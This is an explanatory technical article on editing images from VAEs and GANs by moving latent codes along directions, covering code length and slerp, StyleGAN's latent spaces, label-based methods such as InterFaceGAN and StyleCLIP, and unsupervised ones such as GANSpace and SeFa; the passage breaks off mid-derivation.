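# Editing generated content with latent directions in VAEs and GANs

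## What are VAEs, GANs and latent directions?

A generative model is a program that produces new data resembling a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are two types of generative model. Both compute an image from a short list of numbers called the latent code. A code often has 100 or 512 numbers, while a 1024 by 1024 pixel image has more than three million colour values. The set of all possible codes is the model's latent space.

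Training gives the latent space a structure that makes editing possible, even though nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a code mean. For example, a vector that makes one face smile when added to its code often does the same for other faces. Such a vector is called a latent direction.

### Training a VAE and a GAN

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as a pair of networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code. The code z is a random draw from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with those values. The decoder, which is the VAE's generator, takes z and outputs a distribution over images, and a good decoder makes the original x likely. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the quantity

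L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image x, p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images for the code z, and E is the average over codes from q. The first term rewards reconstruction. The second penalizes q for departing from the prior p(z), which is the same for every image and is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In this Gaussian case it is exactly ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the coordinates, and it is zero only when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1.

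The two terms conflict. An encoder that gave μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image would incur no penalty, but its codes would carry no information about the image. With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could scatter its codes in small, widely separated clusters, and a point between two clusters might decode to nonsense. Training on both terms packs the codes of all the images around the origin. Fresh draws from the prior then tend to decode to plausible images, and neighbouring codes to similar ones. To make the model trainable, Kingma and Welling compute the random draw as z = μ + σε, with ε from a standard Gaussian, so that the error signal can pass back through z to the encoder.

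A GAN does without reconstruction. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator G, which turns a random code into an image, against a discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The objective is

min over G, max over D:  V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random codes z. Updates to D raise V by pushing the scores of real images towards 1 and those of generated images towards 0. Updates to G lower V by raising the scores of generated images. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the data and D outputs ½ everywhere.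 In practice, the generated images are poor early in training, and D scores them so close to 0 that the second term hardly changes with G. They therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a stronger gradient.

For editing, the important difference is that a VAE has an encoder and a plain GAN does not. The encoder turns any photograph into a code in a single pass, and an editor can then change the code and decode it. A plain GAN only turns codes into images. An editor can alter images the GAN generated, because their codes are known, but a photograph first needs inversion, the search for a code that reproduces it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an extra network could be trained for this once the generator was finished. GANs attracted much of the editing work despite lacking an encoder. Image quality is a likely reason, since early VAE samples were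 often blurry.

### From word analogies to faces

The idea of editing by vector arithmetic came from research on language. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) describes networks trained to represent each word as a vector. It cites an earlier finding that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "Queen". In the paper's own analogy tests, the search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question, which made the task somewhat easier than it sounds.

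Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on images. Their model, DCGAN, is a GAN made of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They trained one on about 350,000 face crops from the web, using codes of 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. Then they picked out generated faces that showed a concept, such as a smiling woman, and added and subtracted their codes. When they subtracted the code for a neutral woman from the code for a smiling woman and added the code for a neutral man, the model generated a smiling man.

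The results were unstable when Radford and colleagues used a single face per concept, but became consistent when they averaged the codes of three faces for each concept before doing the sum. They also added small random noise to each resulting code to generate eight neighbours, which were variations on the same picture. Doing the same sum on raw pixels produced only a noisy overlap, because the faces do not line up.

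In one respect this was a harder test than the one with words. A word search returns the nearest existing word, which hides near misses, while the generator has to draw whatever point the arithmetic produces. But the evidence was only a few figures, with no success rate. A "turn" vector was a more informative result. Radford and colleagues built it from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. When they added it in steps to the codes of random faces that had not been used to make the vector, the faces turned.

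### The edit equation

The general form of such an edit is

G(z + αn)

- G is the generator, or in a VAE the decoder. Its weights stay fixed.
- z is the code of the image to edit.
- n is the latent direction, a vector with as many coordinates as z. It might be, for instance, the average code of smiling faces minus the average code of unsmiling ones.
- α is the edit strength, a single number. A positive α gives more of the property, a negative α gives less, and α = 0 returns the original image.

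*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives n a length of 1, so α is the distance the edit moves a code. It assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates, for example, faces with glasses from faces without, and that n is perpendicular to this boundary. The dot product n·z is then the signed distance of a code z from the boundary. If a classifier's score for the property is λ times that distance, the edit adds exactly λα to the score, whatever the starting face. The formula therefore assumes that one vector has the same effect everywhere in the latent space, and some generators satisfy this assumption better than others.

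For Gaussian codes, n·z has a standard deviation of 1. Shen and colleagues calculated that with 512 coordinates, fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. An α of 3 thus moves a face from the boundary past nearly all ordinary faces, and an α well above 5 produces a code of a kind that practically never occurred in training. Strengths from different papers are comparable only if the directions have the same length. For example, *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) transfers an expression by adding λ(w₃ − w₂) to a face's code, where w₂ and w₃ are the codes of one person with a neutral and an expressive face. This λ (unrelated to the factor above) multiplies a difference whose length depends on the two images used.

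### Why the length of a code matters

A generator is reliable only on codes like those it was trained on, and Gaussian codes with many coordinates all have nearly the same length. A code's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so a code with D coordinates has a length close to √D, and when D is large the random variations largely cancel. In 100 dimensions, the length is near 10, with a standard deviation below 1. Typical codes therefore lie in a thin shell far from the origin, even though the probability density is highest at the origin.

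A straight line between two codes passes through the inside of the shell. White (2016) pointed out in *Sampling Generative Networks* that in 100 dimensions the length falls from about 10 at the ends to about 7 in the middle, more than four standard deviations too short. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017) give the calculation in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*. On the line tz₁ + (1 − t)z₂, each coordinate has variance t² + (1 − t)², which is ½ at the midpoint, so the squared length there is about 50 instead of 100, and √50 is about 7.1. Agustsson and colleagues also simulated a million pairs and found that the lengths of the midpoints hardly overlapped with those of ordinary codes. In White's examples from a DCGAN, the images in the middle of a straight path are visibly weaker than those at its ends.

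White's remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations:

slerp(z₁, z₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₂

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and θ is the angle between the two codes, with cos θ = z₁·z₂ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖). The path follows an arc around the origin. Two random codes in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so at the midpoint each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. The squares of those weights add up to 1, so the length stays near 10.

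Analogies have the opposite problem, because they produce codes that are too long. The variances of independent codes add even when the codes are subtracted, so z₃ + (z₂ − z₁) has three times the usual variance. In 100 dimensions, its length is about 17 instead of the usual 10. If each term is instead an average of three independent codes, its variance is a third of the usual, and the length of the sum returns to about 10. DCGAN's uniform codes have a different typical length, but the ratios are the same. This may partly explain why single faces failed for Radford and colleagues and averages of three worked. However, averaging also cancels the hair, lighting and pose peculiar to one face, and they did not separate the two effects.

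A moderate edit is much safer. Adding αn raises a code's squared length by α² on average, so α = 3 increases the length of a 100-dimensional code from 10 to about 10.4, and that of a 512-dimensional code from 22.6 to about 22.8. At α = 10, the 100-dimensional code has a length of about 14, which is far outside the shell.

Later work has shown that the right length is necessary but not sufficient. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which start from a code of pure noise and remove the noise step by step, and related flow-matching models. The models failed to generate an image from a code that had the most likely length but whose coordinates were all equal. In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) show that if the two end codes differ in length, slerp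 can produce codes longer than either. They also averaged the codes of many real images and stretched the average back to the proper length. This stretching magnifies any small offset shared by N codes by a factor of about √N, and with dozens of images the output degenerated.

### The four spaces of StyleGAN

Much of the research on latent directions uses StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced for high-resolution faces in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN computes further sets of numbers between the random code and the image, and an editor can change the numbers at each stage. The edit keeps the same form, except that another vector replaces z and G stands for the part of the network after that vector.

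Z is the space of sampled codes, which have 512 coordinates each. Their distribution is fixed, so the points about code length apply here, and Karras and colleagues used spherical linear interpolation (slerp) in Z.

W is the space of mapped codes. An eight-layer mapping network turns z into a vector w, also with 512 coordinates, and the synthesis network generates the image from w. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can reshape it until the features of faces vary along straighter lines. Karras and colleagues interpolated in W along straight lines. Distance still matters in W, but it is measured from the average w, which gives a kind of average face. Moving a code towards that average tends to improve the image but reduce variety.

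StyleGAN normally sends the same w to all 18 layers of the synthesis network, but in W+ each layer gets its own, which makes 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. Abdal and colleagues adopted this larger space because they could not reproduce photographs acceptably in Z or W. W+ also allows edits at a single scale, since the early layers govern pose and face shape while the late ones mainly govern colour and fine texture.

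S is the space of style values. At each layer, a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts w into styles. These rescale the layer's channels, which are the feature maps the network uses to build the image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, treated the style values as a latent space in its own right. StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, has one style value per channel. Its 1024 by 1024 generator has 9,088 style values, with 6,048 acting on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colours. An edit in S can change a single channel, whereas changing one coordinate of w affects the styles of at least an entire layer.

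W+ and S each have about nine thousand dimensions, but ordinary sampling reaches only a 512-dimensional part of either because it computes every value from a single w. Edits in these spaces can therefore produce combinations of values that ordinary sampling never does, and some of these give images that are not faces. Abdal and colleagues used W+ to obtain recognisable cats, paintings and cars from a StyleGAN trained only on human faces.

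## How is the direction for a named concept computed?

A generator learns without names for the properties of its images, so matching the word "smile" to a latent direction requires outside information. This can come from people who label photographs, a classifier that scores generated images, or a model trained on captions to connect images with text. The simplest method uses labelled photographs and only requires computing averages.

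### The difference of class means

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, set out this method for a VAE whose decoder also served as the generator of a GAN. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph comes with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses" or "bangs", but the training did not use them. Afterwards, Larsen and colleagues ran the images through the encoder and computed for each label

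n = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the mean code of the images with the attribute and μ₀ is the mean code of the images without it. Anything equally common in both groups, such as a dark background, contributes equally to both means and cancels. When they added the direction for bangs to the codes of various faces, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the old.

The method can work with 2,000 labelled faces rather than hundreds of thousands. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, computed an eyeglasses direction from 1,000 faces with eyeglasses and 1,000 without, and a smile direction in the same way. Each of their latent codes had 100 numbers. VanRullen and Reddy (2018), in *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks*, also averaged 1,000 faces per group, with codes of 1,024 numbers.

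A rough calculation shows why this is enough. If each of a code's D coordinates has a standard deviation of about 1 within each group, the difference between the averages of two groups of N codes includes random error of length about √(2D/N). This error is about 0.45 for Hou and colleagues, whose codes have a typical length of 10, and 1.4 for VanRullen and Reddy, whose codes have a typical length of 32. With three faces per group, as in the DCGAN experiments, the error is about 8 for a 100-dimensional code, nearly the length of the code itself.

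### Correcting for correlated labels

More data doesn't help when the two groups differ systematically in something else. Larsen and colleagues warned that their method would have trouble with highly correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their results, the direction for "male" was closely tied to moustaches.

White found a less obvious case in an online service that automatically added and removed smiles. When the service removed a smile, it also made the face more masculine. This happened because men make up about 48% of the unsmiling faces in CelebA but only about 35% of the smiling ones.

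An additive model gives the size of the error. Suppose that every code has the form

z = c + s·v_smile + m·v_male + e

Here c is a constant vector, s is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, m is 1 for a man and 0 otherwise, and e stands for everything else and averages out to zero in each group. The mean code of the smiling faces is then c + v_smile + (17/48)v_male, and that of the unsmiling faces is c + (25/52)v_male. Their difference is

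n = v_smile + (17/48 − 25/52)v_male ≈ v_smile − 0.127v_male

The computed smile direction therefore includes about −0.127 times the male direction. Adding the smile direction makes a face slightly more feminine and subtracting it makes the face slightly more masculine, as White observed. The error grows with the edit strength α. At α = −2, the edit adds about a quarter of the male direction.

White fixed this by copying images until the data were balanced. If all four combinations (smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women) have the same number of images, men make up half of both the smiling and unsmiling groups, so the coefficient of v_male becomes ½ − ½ = 0 and only v_smile remains. Copying an image just gives it more weight in an average, so an editor can get the same result by computing the smile direction separately for men and for women and averaging the two. After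 White balanced the data, removing a smile no longer visibly changed the person's gender.

Balancing the labels also works for correlations that reflect how faces really behave. In CelebA, 36 of the 48 smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 12 of the 52 unsmiling ones. In the additive model, the raw smile direction would contain 0.52 of the open-mouth direction, far more than it would contain of the gender direction. White balanced the smile and open-mouth labels to get a separate direction for each, and could then apply the two to different degrees.

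However, balancing corrects only for labelled properties, and it requires examples of every combination. If a combination is rare, the balanced average depends heavily on a few images, and the peculiarities of those images affect the direction.

### Labels made by an algorithm

To sharpen the output of a VAE, White computed a blur direction from CelebA's label for blurry images and subtracted it from the codes. The faces became sharper but also brighter. White concluded that the people who labelled the images had been more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance the blurry and sharp images by brightness.

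White therefore made the blurred examples artificially, by applying a Gaussian filter to a large set of training images. The encoder converted both the originals and the blurred copies into codes, and the blur direction was the difference between the two means. Each person, pose and background occurs once in each set, so this difference is exactly the average change in the code when an image is blurred. The new direction reduced the blur without the brightening. This method is close to a controlled experiment, while the labelled version is more like an observational study. However, it needs a procedure that changes only the chosen property, which is easy for blur but hard for age.

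### Reading a property with a dot product

A latent direction can also detect an attribute. White took the dot product n·z of a direction n with a face's latent code z, and predicted that the face had the attribute if the result exceeded a threshold. Over the 40 CelebA attributes, this classifier averaged 86% accuracy with a VAE and 84% with a GAN trained together with an encoder. The best purpose-built system in White's comparison averaged 87%.

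For each attribute, Hou and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier to the codes. Average accuracy was 87.0% and 88.7% with two versions of their VAE. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the difference of means seems to capture most of the attribute information that a linear classifier can extract from such codes.

These averages make the directions look better than they are. Few people in the photographs are bald, for example, so a classifier that always predicted "not bald" would score very well. Attributes that split the data nearly in half, such as smiling, are more informative. Always predicting "not smiling" would be right for only 52% of the faces. White's smile direction reached 87% with the VAE but only 68% with the GAN, a much larger gap than the one between the overall averages of 86% and 84%.

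### The normal of a classifier's boundary

A threshold on n·z divides the latent space along a flat boundary perpendicular to n. An editor can also work in the other order: first fit the boundary that best separates the two groups, then use its perpendicular, or normal, as the latent direction. InterFaceGAN takes this route. Its pipeline also solves a problem specific to GANs, where labelled photographs are of little use because a plain GAN can't encode them. Shen and colleagues generated the examples themselves, so that each image came with its code:

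1. They drew 500,000 random codes and generated an image from each.
2. They scored every image with a separate network, which they had trained on the CelebA labels, for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They computed the pose of the head from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.
3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 images with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the codes of a random 70% of these images and kept 30% for testing. A linear SVM looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, and penalizes examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side.
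5. They scaled the normal of the boundary to length 1, which gave n.

Shen and colleagues needed the large sample partly because few generated faces wore glasses. They kept only the images with extreme scores because the scoring network was unreliable on ambiguous images, such as those of middle-aged people.

They applied the method to StyleGAN and to PGGAN, an earlier face generator that receives the code only at its first layer. Shen, Gu and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, the conference paper on the method, give the accuracy of each PGGAN boundary on the 6,000 held-out extremes and on the 480,000 images outside the extremes:

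| Attribute | Held-out extremes | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that a flat boundary separates each attribute well. The figures above 95% are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they come from faces with extreme scores, where a moderately good linear relationship is enough for a nearly perfect result. Suppose that the age score and the distance n·z follow a joint Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If they agree in sign for 75.3% of all faces, their correlation is about 0.71. About 99% of the faces in the top and bottom 2% would then fall on the correct side, slightly more than the 97.9% observed.

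The lower figures may arise because the scoring network mislabels ambiguous faces, as Shen and colleagues suggest for the similar gap they found in StyleGAN's space Z. The property might also depend on the code in ways that no flat boundary captures. In StyleGAN, boundaries in W separated the full set of images much better than boundaries in Z, even though the same scoring network produced the labels in both cases, so its mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

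The labels can come from people instead of a classifier. Shen and colleagues also marked 4,000 flawed PGGAN images by hand and fitted a boundary for image quality. Moving latent codes towards the higher-quality side of this boundary repaired some of the visible defects.

### When the two estimates agree

A difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. A classifier also takes account of how the codes spread around those centres. If the two groups are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the best linear classifier has the normal

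w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression, another common linear classifier, gives the same direction under these assumptions. If the groups' shared covariance is also isotropic, meaning that the codes spread equally in every direction, then Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Σ⁻¹ then changes only the vector's length, so the two methods give the same direction.

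The difference of means can point in a different direction from Fisher's. For example, suppose the codes have two coordinates, and the group means differ by 2 in the first and are equal in the second. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The difference of means is (2, 0), but Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.6), which is 31 degrees away. Fisher's classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel some of the random variation in the first, which raises accuracy from 84% to 89%. However, editing with the same vector also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property.

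*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states that the directions agree exactly when the difference of means is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance, meaning that the matrix stretches or shrinks it without turning it. Isotropic groups always satisfy this condition.

For a full random sample of codes from a standard Gaussian, such as a typical GAN's space Z, Fisher's direction is the same as the difference of means, apart from sampling error, however the codes are divided into two groups. Let Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the group means, and let p be the share of codes in one group. The overall covariance is the identity matrix I, which is the sum of the within-group covariance and p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, the part due to the distance between the means. The within-group covariance is therefore I − p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, which only rescales Δ, so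 Fisher's direction is parallel to Δ. Fitting such a classifier in Z therefore doesn't remove correlations like the one White found. Shen and colleagues dealt with those in a separate step, by subtracting one direction's projection onto another.

InterFaceGAN's SVM differs from this ideal case because it is trained only on the most extreme examples and depends most on those near the boundary. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) reports a simulation with equal covariances in which the SVM's direction was only 2.7 degrees from Fisher's. It adds that SVMs generally give a different boundary when the groups overlap, have unequal covariances or differ in size.

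The choice between the SVM's normal and the difference of means matters more in W, whose codes have no fixed distribution, and to some extent in a VAE, whose codes match the prior only approximately. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two methods on the activations of image classifiers. They used pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp pasted onto a photograph of a skin lesion, so they could measure the true change in the activations. The SVM's normal separated the two groups better, but the difference of means was closer to the true change in every convolutional layer they tested. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in language models, too, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for changing it.

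The covariance adjustment has one advantage for editing, which is that it can reduce the effect of unbalanced groups. In the additive model of smiling faces, each group contains both men and women, which spreads the codes along v_male. If everything else varies equally in all directions, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the unwanted −0.127v_male relative to v_smile. A difference of means is the better default when the groups are balanced. A classifier may partly correct an imbalance, but it may also bring in irrelevant coordinates.

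### Directions from text

Both methods need a new set of labels or a new classifier for every concept. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, replaced them with a written description. Their method relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network converts an image into a vector and the other does the same for text, and training gives matching images and texts similar vectors. StyleCLIP uses CLIP in three ways, all with StyleGAN2:

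- **Optimization** changes the W+ code of one image step by step until CLIP rates the result as close to the text. Penalties keep the code near its starting point and preserve the person's identity. Each edit takes about 98 seconds.
- **A mapper** is a network that takes a W+ code and outputs the change to make to it. Training takes 10 to 12 hours for each text, but an edit then takes 75 milliseconds.
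- **A global direction** is a single vector in S for all images. It requires four hours of preparation for each generator, after which new texts need no training and an edit takes 72 milliseconds.

Only the global direction is a latent direction in the sense of the edit equation. The mapper's results helped to justify using it. Patashnik and colleagues compared the changes that a mapper made to different faces for the same text, and found that they pointed in similar directions. For the eight texts they tested, the average cosine similarity was between 0.73 and 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Using one vector for all faces loses some, but not most, of the mapper's adaptation to each face.

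To compute a global direction, Patashnik and colleagues start with two descriptions, such as "a sports car" and "a car". They insert each into a set of sentence templates ("a bad photo of a…", "a painting of a…") and average the resulting CLIP vectors for each description. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the text direction Δt. Subtracting the neutral description has the same purpose as subtracting μ₀ from μ₁.

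The next step finds the style channels that move images in this direction. For each channel c, the generator makes 100 pairs of images in which only that channel differs, set five standard deviations below its starting value in one image and five above in the other. CLIP turns each pair into a difference Δi_c. The relevance of the channel is the average dot product

R_c = E[Δi_c · Δt]

The latent direction Δs equals R_c in every channel c where |R_c| is at least a threshold β, and 0 elsewhere. The edited image is G(s + αΔs), where s is the vector of style values.

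The threshold β gives an editor a control that the earlier methods lack. With the text "grey hair" and a high β, only the hair changes. Lowering β includes more channels in the edit, so wrinkles and changes in face shape also appear. An editor may want a low threshold for a concept such as age, which combines several visible changes.

The method assumes that a difference between two texts points the same way in CLIP's space as the corresponding difference between images. Patashnik and colleagues expect this to hold only in well-trained parts of the space. Global directions also did worse on specific or drastic changes. The direction for "Trump" produced blonde hair and a squint but not his identity, which the mapper captured better. Tigers turned easily into lions but in some cases failed to turn into wolves. The global direction was better than the mapper at removing wrinkles because it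 left other features mostly unchanged. A new concept needs no labeled images, but its direction depends on what CLIP associates with the words, and an editor can't rebalance CLIP's training data as White rebalanced CelebA.

### Choosing the edit strength

If the difference of means isn't rescaled, setting α = 1 moves a code by the distance between the average code for faces without the attribute and the average code for faces with it. Hou and colleagues increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the smile grew gradually.

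This scale can differ considerably from InterFaceGAN's, where the direction has length 1. If an attribute depended only on n·z in Z and split the codes in half, the difference of means over all codes would have a length of about 1.6. Using only the top and bottom 2% of codes, as InterFaceGAN's training set does, would give a length of about 4.8.

The result of an edit also depends on the starting point. An edit of α = 3 moves a face from n·z = −2 to 1, just past the boundary, but moves another from 2 to 5, where random codes almost never occur. To bring different faces to the same distance d from the boundary, an editor can set α = d − n·z for each.

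To compare methods fairly, Patashnik and colleagues adjusted the edit strength α for each method until a classifier's raw score for the attribute changed by the same amount, and then looked at what else had changed. In their examples, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit could alter the person's identity considerably, while StyleCLIP's preserved it. For everyday edits of real faces, they suggest starting with α = 3 and a β that leaves 20 channels active.

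Shen and colleagues call the main limit on α the distance effect. Edits near the boundary worked well, but as a code moved further away, the face stopped looking like the same person. They put the threshold at a distance of 5. This problem is hard to detect from the code's length, because moving a typical 512-dimensional code 5 units from the boundary only increases its length from 22.6 to 23.2, and only n·z becomes abnormal. If α keeps growing, αn eventually outweighs z, and all faces approach the same extreme image.

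Editing some attributes changes a face's identity more than editing others. Shen and colleagues compared faces before and after editing with a face-recognition network, on a scale where 0 means no change in identity. In PGGAN, smile edits scored 0.24, compared with 0.53 for age, 0.55 for eyeglasses and 0.61 for gender. Edits in StyleGAN's W generally preserved identity better, scoring 0.21 for smile and 0.40 for gender. Pose was an exception, scoring 0.46 in W and 0.41 in Z. Long moves also worked better in W. For example, a large change of pose altered the person's skin colour in Z but not in W. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure of long moves to the assumption that one straight direction works everywhere, and suggest that non-linear edits might avoid it.

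## Can useful directions be found without labels?

Methods that rely on labels can only find directions for properties that someone thought to label. Four unsupervised methods, which use no labels, compute a list of candidate directions from the generator alone. A person then looks at edited images to find out what each direction does. These methods sometimes find edits that nobody had asked for, such as turning the background of a photograph white. They differ mainly in the mathematical test they use to choose the candidates.

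### Directions in which the codes vary most

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

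PCA is useless in Z, where the codes vary equally in every direction. For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, Härkönen and colleagues therefore applied it in W:

1. They drew a million random codes z and ran them through the mapping network to get a million codes w.
2. They computed the 512 principal components of these codes, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer.
3. They edited images by adding a multiple of one component to w, either at every layer or only at some.

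A component's effect depends heavily on the layers where it is added. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component turns the head but also changes the person's apparent gender. When Härkönen and colleagues added it only at the first three of the 18 layers, it mostly just turned the head. The eleventh component, added at two of the middle layers, changes hair colour.

BigGAN, a GAN that generates photographs of a thousand kinds of object, has no mapping network and so no W. For this model, Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the activations of the first linear layer and then carried each component back to Z by regression. If x_j is the coordinate of image j along a component and z_j is its code, the latent direction u is the vector that minimizes

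Σ_j ‖x_j u − z_j‖²

The solution, u = Σ x_j z_j / Σ x_j², is a weighted sum of codes. The codes of images at one end of the component get positive weights, and those at the other end get negative weights. The sum resembles a difference of class means, with the coordinate x_j in place of a label. BigGAN also feeds the code into its later layers, so an editor can again restrict an edit to some of them.

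In every model Härkönen and colleagues tried, large changes in viewpoint and layout appeared only in the first 20 components. Later components changed appearance, background and detail. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 components are enough to preserve a face's overall appearance. They account for 85% of the variance in W, whereas 100 random perpendicular directions would account for about 20% on average. The other 412 components make subtle but visible adjustments.

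Härkönen and colleagues compared principal components with random directions in a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. When they fixed a code's first eight coordinates along the principal components and randomized the other 504, the cat's pose stayed roughly the same while its appearance changed. When they randomized only the first eight, the pose changed and the appearance stayed the same. With random directions, randomizing eight coordinates changed almost nothing, and fixing eight while randomizing the rest preserved almost nothing. This is partly because eight random directions hold only about 1.6% of the variance on average. The clean separation of pose and appearance is stronger evidence that the principal components are meaningful, because the difference in variance doesn't explain it.

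The components also need different edit strengths. The first ten or so work well up to about two standard deviations from the average, and beyond that the images become unrealistic. But a later component that makes faces rounder still works at 20.

### Directions that change the first layer most

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no samples at all. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's weights. The first step of most generators is a linear map plus a constant, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of weights. Adding αn to the code gives

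A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The edit therefore changes the first layer by αAn, whatever the starting code. If An is zero, the edit does nothing. Shen and Zhou looked for the direction n of length 1 that makes the change as large as possible, which means maximizing

‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

The quantity to maximize is nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives AᵀAn = λn, so n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Its eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖², so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues give further directions, perpendicular to the first and to each other.

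A small example shows the calculation. Let

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so that AᵀA = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

The eigenvalues of AᵀA are 9 and 1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A step of length 1 changes the layer's output by √9 = 3 along the first eigenvector and by 1 along the second, so SeFa ranks (1, 1)/√2 first.

For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that converts w into style values. Shen and Zhou stacked the matrices of several layers to find directions for a group of layers at once. The calculation takes less than a second per model. In a generator trained on cars, directions from the early layers tended to rotate the car, those from the middle layers changed its shape, and those from the late layers changed its colour.

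Later layers can amplify some changes and suppress others, so a large change in the first layer may not produce a large or meaningful change in the image. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge the top 50 directions for each group of layers in five generators. For the earliest layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 directions counted as meaningful, depending on the generator.

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which uses labels. They edited 2,000 PGGAN faces along each direction and measured the average change in a classifier's score. SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, against 0.53 for InterFaceGAN, and its gender direction changed the gender score by 0.55, against 0.59. SeFa did worse on age, with 0.34 against 0.50. It found no separate direction for eyeglasses, which change too little of the image to rank highly. But it found directions for hairstyle and brightness,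 for which InterFaceGAN would have needed new classifiers.

SeFa had a modest advantage over GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on faces. It changed the intended scores by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace, and people judging 2,000 edits preferred SeFa's in 59% of cases.

### How GANSpace and SeFa are related

*OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is almost a form of PCA. SeFa uses the eigenvectors of AᵀA. PCA on the rows of A would instead use the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which differs from AᵀA mainly because PCA first subtracts the average row. On this view, SeFa does roughly to the weights what GANSpace does to the codes.

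In one case the two methods give the same answer. Suppose that z is a standard Gaussian code and y = Az + b, as in the first linear layer of BigGAN. The covariance of y is AAᵀ, so a principal component v satisfies AAᵀv = λv. The regression back to Z then gives u = Aᵀv/λ. Multiplying by AᵀA gives

AᵀA(Aᵀv) = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) = λAᵀv

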